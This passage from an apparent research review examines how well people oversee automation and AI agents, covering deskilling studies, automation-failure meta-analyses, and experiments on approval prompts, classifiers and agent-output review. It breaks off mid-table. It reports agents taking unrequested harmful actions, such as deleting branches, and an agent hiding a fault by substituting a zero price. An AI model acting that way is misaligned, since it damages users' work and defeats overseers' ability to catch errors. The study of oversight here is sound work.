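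The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the centres had the tool. The patients or the working conditions may have changed, but doctors becoming less attentive could also explain this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians.

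Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

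| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on days when it was off | Without AI, after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not studied |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not studied | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not studied | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds at the start (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69. The Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

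Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. In that case the doctors had probably lost attention or effort rather than ability. That would still be bad news for people who use an AI agent every day, because they never stop using it for the effect to wear off. Neither team measured how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes, so the studies tested a skill needed for oversight but not oversight itself.

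### Whether programmers learn less

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them knew Python but had never used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

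The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to the news site InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which are the closest to oversight because they test whether people can find errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and fixed them alone. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn by acting and seeing what happens.

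How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four participants who let it write all the code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so those who were keener to learn may have asked better questions.

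In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the blogger Goedecke questions whether the study proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The study doesn't show that they were slower. It also doesn't show a general loss of ability, because the quiz came right after the tasks and covered one unfamiliar library. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study the library. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents, since users don't even have to write questions, but they tested only a chat assistant.

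Other studies of programmers have mixed results. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had trained with an AI code generator did no worse a week later than those who had trained without one. They had also modified code by hand during the training, which may have helped. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming-contest website. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the teams for two elite competitions. The exception could mean that strong programmers use AI differently, or that people who let it replace practice never reach those teams.

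On this evidence, people who hand over a task they have never learned probably learn less from it, but lasting skill loss among experts is unproven. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why larger claims are hard to test. Experiments can measure learning but are small, and the usage data that companies collect from huge numbers of people don't record what those people learn.

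### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that the way companies now build and deploy agents weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge people need to supervise them, a thesis they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper and contains no new experiment.

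Mitchell and colleagues take their evidence from other people's work. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and complaints from developers that reviewing an agent's work is stultifying.

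Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence is about people who let AI do their work, which is different from overseeing it. A programmer might get better at reviewing by reading every change carefully, or worse by approving everything unread, and they don't separate these cases. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that delegating can leave people less able to oversee AI.

The paper's most original argument is about training. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. A tired user may approve a plan because it reads smoothly, and if the developer counts that as a success, the next version of the agent may learn to write plans that are even easier to approve, which users then scrutinise even less. Each step is plausible, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that flattered them. But they call the loop "potential" and present no measurements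 of it in working agents.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply, correctly, that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. Their other reply, that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt, is less convincing, because the same improvements could leave fewer errors to catch.

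### An objection to the usual remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to use better design, training and work rules to protect people's ability to oversee. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, the safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) doubt the thinking behind many such remedies. They argue that their field relies on training, procedures, design and yet more automation to make people behave uniformly, as if they were unreliable machine parts. But system designers and procedure writers cannot foresee all the conditions in which people will work. Systems function because people adjust what they do, so a remedy that suppresses these adjustments can make matters worse.

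Hollnagel and Dekker describe heart surgery teams who had a new patient-monitoring system. Before each operation, the staff went through a long routine of connecting, labelling and rearranging so that the screen would show rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the designers had not planned it.

Hollnagel and Dekker oppose training that limits people to prescribed responses. Bainbridge had made a similar point when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. But Hollnagel and Dekker don't reject all training. They criticise Boeing for insisting that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training for the 737 MAX, which left the pilots unaware of software that could force the nose down.

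Their paper argues from examples and doesn't weigh the adjustments that help against those that do harm, such as when officers raised the cruise ship's steering limits to silence its alarms. Still, the objection is useful to anyone who writes rules for supervising AI agents. Suppose a company requires its programmers to read every command before they approve it. A programmer who skims the commands that only list files and slows down at each deletion is breaking the rule, but may well catch more mistakes than a colleague who spends three seconds on every command.

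## Predicting how people cope when automation fails

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more of a job people hand over to automation, the worse they should cope when it fails. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this by having people do the same task at different levels of automation and then making the automation fail. If the level predicts how well people recover, a designer can estimate, before building an agent, how much worse people would recover from its failures if it took more initiative.

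### Two early experiments

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules), and varied how much control each person kept. People with less control tended to know less about the current situation, and when the expert system failed, those who knew less took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people took in information passively when the system worked out what to do.

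Human-factors researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. It means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. An experimenter can measure it by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking about the current state.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) looked more closely at which part of the work the computer did. They divided a control task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people did the task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times.

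The results depended on which function was automated. When the computer handled implementation, people performed best while everything worked but found it harder to recover from a failure. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly. When the person and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone. This pattern is hard to predict from a single number for the level of automation.

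### Eighteen experiments combined

Single experiments like these were small, and their results conflicted. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends a 2014 meta-analysis that combined 18 of them. DOA stands for degree of automation. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails.

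For the meta-analysis, the researchers searched for studies from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each study, with manual work at zero and higher ranks for automation at a later stage or a higher level. They could not rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a later one, but none of the 18 studies required this comparison.

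They also ranked the results, and gave two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when the rankings are exactly opposite, to +1, when they are the same. In the version that allows for ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n-t_a)(n-t_r)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs of conditions, $C$ the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $D$ the pairs they put in opposite orders, and $t_a$ and $t_r$ the pairs tied on automation and on the result. Suppose a study tests three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which don't differ. Two of the three pairs agree and one is tied, so tau is $2/\sqrt{3 \times 2}$, or 0.82.

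The researchers averaged the taus for each kind of result:

| Measure | Studies | Average tau | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task after automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Side task while automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

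The benefit in routine work is clear. Tau was positive in 12 of the 16 studies and negative in one. The evidence for worse recovery is weaker. Of the nine results, five were negative, three were at or near zero and one was positive. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect effects only in the expected direction. A two-sided test of the recovery result would give a p-value of about 0.06.

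The workload result is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a t-statistic of −1.28 from 12 studies, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11, not 0.056. Six studies found that workload fell with more automation, four found no relationship and two found that it rose. One of those two was Endsley and Kaber's, but the single ranking doesn't show that workload in their experiment fell when the computer selected the option.

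The average also gives every study the same weight, whatever its size. Tau describes only the order of the conditions, so a study in which people took half a second longer to recover could have the same tau as one in which they crashed an aircraft.

The meta-analysis found no safe medium level of automation. Each increase seemed to bring some further risk of poor recovery. Some researchers had hoped that a medium level would bring most of the benefits and few of the costs, and Endsley and Kiris's results had suggested that it might.

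### The boundary between informing and choosing

People's ability to recover from failures may drop sharply when automation goes from informing them to also choosing what to do. Six of the 18 studies compared conditions on either side of that boundary, and their average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery.

The suggested explanation is that choosing an action forces people to think about the situation. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they generate it themselves, which is called the generation effect. If an email agent tells its user that two meetings clash, the user has to consider who will be at each one before deciding which to decline. If the agent picks which meeting to decline and the user only agrees, the user can skip that step, and will know less if the choice turns out to be wrong.

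This is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six studies measured recovery, with taus of −0.82 and −1.00, and Onnasch and Manzey, who also worked on the meta-analysis, co-wrote both. The researchers also found the boundary while searching the results for something that would explain the differences between studies, which makes it more likely that the pattern is due to chance. Endsley and Kaber's experiment only partly fits the boundary, because its participants were more aware of the situation when the computer made the choice.

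Differences in practice time, the number of simultaneous tasks, participants' expertise and display design did not explain the results either. NASA slides nevertheless recommend reducing the problems after a failure by making automation transparent, so that people can see what it is doing. The meta-analysis included so few studies that it could easily have missed such a benefit.

The paper recommends that people keep some part in both choosing and carrying out actions where recovering from automation failure matters a lot. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence doesn't establish it as a rule.

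### Whether the trade-off holds for professionals

Kaber and his critics Jamieson and Skraaning disagree about how to describe automation and about whether laboratory results can predict what happens in complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies had participants who weren't students. One of the four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and two others used air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

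These four studies show no consistent trade-off. But only the one with air traffic controllers measured recovery, and it found no significant effect. The evidence about professionals is therefore incomplete and doesn't show that they are immune to the trade-off.

Kaber agrees that research should move away from artificial tasks, but he wants more detailed models of the levels of automation, backed by more data. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that either will help. They quote a 1985 warning by Price that the necessary data on human performance "do not now exist, and they probably never will". They suspect that the idea of levels itself is the problem, and would rather build knowledge from prototypes and realistic simulations.

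They had worked on such simulations themselves. In their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they describe reanalysing four older studies from nuclear power plant simulators.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when operators had dropped out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

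Another study, from 1998, raised doubts about the levels themselves. Experts had classified six scenarios by their level of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm their classifications from records of how often and how long the automatic devices were active. Depending on how they did the calculation, they could justify almost any classification.

The other two studies, both from 2002, were controlled experiments on automated procedures, in which a computer helps operators work through the steps of a task. In the first, the automation made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. According to the slides, most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures.

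Jamieson and Skraaning published the second and most important experiment as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked in a full simulator of a nuclear control room, using procedures with four degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers found no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

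Wickens and colleagues object that this was not a proper test. It included no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether routine gains came with worse recovery. Only eight crews took part, too few to rule out a meaningful difference. The study measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what those readings currently were, so it did not test whether they knew, for example, if a valve was open.

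They also object that only a valve in the plant failed, while the automated procedures kept working. This is their least convincing objection, because operators of automated plants have to deal with failed equipment as well as failed software. But it does mean that the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the automated procedures give bad instructions.

The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect better than their measured performance did. With more automation, they reported more difficulty staying in the loop and poorer cooperation with the system. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance hadn't changed. Wickens and colleagues reply that the ratings addressed the research question most directly. Still, the experiment found evidence only that operators felt out of the loop, not that they failed to handle faults.

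In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion that designers of complex systems should be cautious about the lumberjack effect. They are right to urge caution, but their experiment is too small to show that the effect disappears among professionals. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open.

### A recent check from driving

Driving offers evidence from a complex task that ordinary people do every day. Many new cars can steer and control their speed in some conditions, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare partially automated driving with manual driving.

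The differences below are in standard deviations. A positive number means that the measure was higher with partial automation.

| Measure | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-relevant areas | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing other things, such as using a phone | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |

On average, supervising the car took about as much mental effort as driving it, which is another reason to doubt that automation reliably reduces workload. But when drivers had a second task both while driving and while supervising, they rated driving as more demanding by 0.58 standard deviations. Without a second task, there was no significant difference. Automation may free some mental capacity that people notice only when they have something else to do.

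Drivers did look away from the road more. Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference between studies in simulators and on real roads, although only six of the 17 samples came from real roads. They suggest that drivers get bored and look for stimulation elsewhere. So people can pay less attention to automation in ordinary use as well as in laboratory tasks.

The result for other activities is less certain. It came mainly from three simulator samples, where the difference was 0.76. On real roads it was 0.11 and could have been zero. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias (striking results getting published more often) in the data on workload and other activities, but not in the data on where drivers looked.

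The meta-analysis supports one step in the lumberjack argument, that people pay less attention when automation does more. It doesn't test whether they then respond worse to a failure, and a driver who glances at a passing field can still brake in time.

### How far the evidence applies to AI agents

In the 2014 meta-analysis, "failure" meant a complete breakdown, in which the automation stopped and the person had to do the task by hand. The closest equivalent is an AI agent that stops with an error message halfway through moving some files. This can be a nuisance, but at least the user knows about it.

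An agent can make a mistake and keep working with no sign that anything is wrong, for example by sending a well-written email with the wrong price in it. The meta-analysis doesn't report separately how often people notice such mistakes. Its measure of situation awareness includes some cases where people followed bad advice without realising it, but combines them with results from questionnaires and other tests.

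Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In an elementary failure, the automation itself breaks, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but in conditions its designers hadn't planned for, it may hide a fault in another part of the plant, or two automatic systems may work against each other. Skraaning cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the automation worked as designed but received unreliable input.

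Many mistakes by AI agents resemble systemic failures. An agent that replaces a missing price with zero is hiding a fault, and one that tries to delete a colleague's branches may be following its instructions as it understands them. Skraaning describes simulator experiments on how operators handle systemic failures, but gives no results. Research on older automation is therefore least useful for the kind of failure that users of agents probably most need to catch.

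The automation in the experiments also had a fixed function, so researchers could compare degrees of automation on the same work. An AI agent may search for information, choose an action and carry it out within a minute, then switch to a different kind of task, so no single level of automation describes its work.

In one respect, the laboratory studies may fit users of AI agents better than they fit nuclear operators. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most participants were students with a few hours of training, and many people who use an agent have no training at all. But the tasks in the studies don't resemble what these users may ask an agent to do, which can be as complicated as building an online shop.

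The possible boundary between informing and choosing is the most useful idea to test with agents. An approval prompt falls on the choosing side, because the agent has picked the action and the user only has to agree. If the boundary is real, a programmer who selects which old branches to delete from a list should understand the situation better than one who approves the agent's selection, even though both have to click before anything is deleted. The trade-off is that the first programmer would spend more time on the task.

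A designer needs to know the size of each effect to decide whether that time is worth spending. Suppose an agent saves its user two minutes by sending a reply without asking, but each bad reply takes three hours to fix. Sending without asking then saves time overall only if fewer than about one reply in 91 is bad. If the user would have caught only half of the bad replies when asked, the limit rises to about one in 46. The experiments on older automation rank conditions from better to worse, so they don't provide the agent's error rate or the share of its errors that the user would catch.

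## Measuring how well people oversee AI agents

Since 2025, several research teams have measured what share of an AI agent's errors people catch. The results range from about one in twenty to more than four in five, partly because people can step in before the agent starts, at each action, while it works or after it has finished.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers about how they oversee agents at work. The developers described four forms of oversight. In a priori control, they set limits before giving the agent a task. In co-planning, they work out the approach with the agent. In real-time monitoring, they watch the agent and intervene. In post hoc review, they check its output. Approval prompts are not a separate form in this scheme, although many agents rely on them.

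Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers also asked what people did before, during and after a task, so the order partly reflects the questions. Measuring how many errors people catch takes an experiment rather than interviews.

### Before the agent starts

One developer kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Such a list works even when nobody is watching, but only against mistakes the developer has thought of. Another developer constantly revised a file of standing instructions that explained the code to the agent. Written instructions are weaker than a deny list because agents sometimes ignore them. Some developers left every setting at its default, and several felt they had little control over the agent whatever they did.

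This kind of oversight has no detection rate. If a limit prevents a mistake, nobody gets the chance to catch it.

Co-planning takes more work. The developers drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and broke large tasks into small pieces they could test separately. One had learned not to leave the agent alone with a whole project, because it would make a technical decision in one part and a conflicting one hours later. But the developers often couldn't tell in advance how much detail the agent needed. One gave the example of a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may add T as just another stop, when the program needs a setting for how long the break lasts.

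A person who approves a high-level plan also can't catch an error in the details of a step, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. A plan to invite eight colleagues to dinner looks the same whether or not the agent has the right address for each of them. Several of the developers nevertheless reviewed the finished work by checking the plan, because that was easier than checking the code, and assumed the agent had followed it.

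*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what planning achieves by comparing four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. Computer-use agents operate websites and programs as a person would, by clicking and typing. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between the person and the agent, and in how closely the person stayed engaged.

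Agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stepping in to correct such an action once it was visible. Across all four strategies, the choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to than whether they could correct them. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

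Planning can therefore reduce harm without improving the user's ability to catch errors. Suppose an agent takes 20 problematic actions and its user corrects half of them, so ten do damage. If planning cuts the number of problematic actions to ten and the user still corrects half, only five do damage. The detection rate is 50% in both cases, so a researcher who measured only this rate would wrongly conclude that planning didn't help.

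*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues more broadly that people have to supervise agents mainly by planning and instructing beforehand and by learning from the results afterwards, because close monitoring defeats the purpose of an agent that can work alone. Chen and colleagues' results support the argument for planning. They also suggest that people need help during the work, because planning didn't prevent every problematic action and people didn't reliably correct those that remained.

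### At each action

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default, a setting that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls Manual mode. Anthropic then made auto mode, which uses a classifier, the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with the largest published experiment on how well people use approval prompts.

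Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew only that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

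The testers refused it 143 times out of 1,053, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the comparison follows from that:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Putting such a tester behind the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. A person who saw only the few commands that a classifier flagged as doubtful might read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

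Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, a drop this large fits the common complaint that people stop reading prompts after a while.

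It is less clear whether the testers lost the ability to recognise danger. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′). In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused 3% of the harmless commands early on, their sensitivity was about 0.9. If that rate had fallen to 0.5% by the fiftieth prompt, their sensitivity would still have been about 0.9, even though they now caught only 5% of the dangerous commands. In that case, they would have become more willing to approve any command without getting worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

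The experiment has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, or less careful when nobody is evaluating them. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so we can't tell whether about one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads about one prompt in seven. Employers could look for careful reviewers only in the first case.

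The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, so testers would probably have caught even fewer mistakes like the branch deletion at Anthropic. The classifier would probably have done worse too, since it missed 17% of real overreaching actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

People do far better when they expect trouble. The software developer Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 rounds. The average player caught about two in three threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous.

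The two groups may have differed in skill, and they saw different commands. But the players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in real work. This probably explains a good part of the gap. It also made some players too suspicious. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the others blocked everything. At the other extreme, 7% of players approved every command.

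Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that allow this use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a database that a company relies on. Of the manual-approval sessions, 6.3% contained an action at least that harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

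This comparison is closer to real work than the experiment but is weaker evidence about cause. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, the share with serious harm would look lower in auto mode even if the agents did equal damage. The gap did hold at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, so it at least doesn't depend on which level is used as the cutoff.

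Both results come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. It still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure if someone reviewing a few risky changes is more attentive than a tester clicking through dozens of routine prompts.

### While the agent works

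The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents at work. Most read an agent's reasoning only when something prompted them to, and they treated an unusually long run or conversation as a sign of trouble. Dhanorkar and colleagues think monitoring seemed unnecessary because the developers split up tasks and the agent soon finished each small piece. Noticing a problem in time didn't always help. One developer found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

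Some agents require people to watch them. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, has a "watch mode" that requires the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version of this arrangement on web pages with manipulative designs, known as dark patterns. A typical one is a pre-ticked box giving consent to share the customer's data.

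The researchers built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 dark patterns. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks alone, such as buying a product or posting a comment. They then watched recordings of Operator doing another eight. They could pause a recording, skip the task if they disagreed with the agent, or let the recording continue, which counted as approval.

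Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when overseeing Operator. Tang and colleagues' figures show that people did better when overseeing Operator on ten patterns, did worse on two, and avoided the manipulation every time in both conditions on the other four, although the paper's count of patterns on which oversight helped is 14.

It is doubtful how much of the improvement came from the overseers. Tang and colleagues had also tested Operator by itself. It avoided eleven of the manipulations and stopped to ask its user about the other five, so the overseer's judgement mattered most on those five:

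| Dark pattern | Operator by itself | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting chosen in advance | Asked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | Asked | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | Asked | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | Asked | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | Asked | 40% | 25% |
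| Average of the other eleven | Avoided all | 90% | 98% |

On the five patterns where Operator stopped to ask, overseers avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% when they worked alone. The rate in each row comes from about eleven people, so it is imprecise.

Part of the overseers' improvement also came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't noticed. These cases counted as successes, but every website in the study contained a manipulation, so the study couldn't measure how often the same caution would have ended a good purchase.

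People who watched the agent also tended to look only where it was looking. When the agent picked a product, several participants ignored the rest of the page, including manipulative claims about other items. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only on returning to the page that they might be too small. Participants said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of the tasks they did alone, though a difference this small could be chance.

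Watching took effort as well. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed something. Thirteen had to guess why the agent acted as it did. Mitchell and colleagues note that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a tool, can be practically impossible to answer. The evidence on effort comes from interviews, so it doesn't show how much effort watching took or whether that effort caused people to miss manipulations.

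Pausing a recording is also easier than stopping an agent that is about to place an order. The participants used invented personal details and had no money at stake. A live agent would have been slower, and people might have stopped watching while they waited. But they might have watched more closely if the agent had been spending their own money.

Research outside software and shopping is scarce. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, they concluded that intervention works only if people know enough, see enough and have enough control to act before a small mistake becomes serious. These requirements resemble epistemic access and causal power, two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, but place more emphasis on timing. Timing matters because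 an agent that acts across many systems can spread a mistake before anyone understands it.

### After the agent has finished

The 17 developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight. How carefully they reviewed it depended on the project. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

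Even the careful reviewers took longer to understand the code because they hadn't written it. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. The reviewers also had to start again after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others.

So the developers took shortcuts, such as skimming summaries and treating passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some trusted the agent more when they knew less. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Others ran the same request through two agents and felt safer if the answers agreed.

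Dhanorkar and colleagues defend such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody has time to check everything. But whether a shortcut is safe depends on the kind of error. Tests catch only errors that make a test fail, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 36 programmers, found that people often missed defects that passed the checks. Two agents can also agree because they make the same mistake.

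A better display might make a thorough review less tedious. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) explored this idea in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots.

In the first study, people used the system as it was. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and check the record of its steps. One task was to find how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of twelve completed attempts, ten ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't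 using the official website and said that this rather defeated the purpose, but still trusted it.

Some errors were hard to define. In one task, an aquarium charged different prices on different days, and participants disagreed about which to use. In another, one person noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five were probably enough. Counting this as a missed error would underestimate that person's attention.

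For the second study, the researchers manually created three new summaries of an agent's work. A flowchart showed the steps the agent had taken. A cited summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example, that the family would bring no guests. Participants judged each answer right or wrong, or said there was too little information to tell.

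| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart seems to have made errors harder to notice by making the agent's approach look sensible. Participants often approved a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable or matched what they would have done. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong line of a web page. Each summary came with its own three questions, however, so the specification may have done well partly because its questions were easier.

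In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record of the agent's steps. Clicking any requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

| | Old display | New display |
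|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
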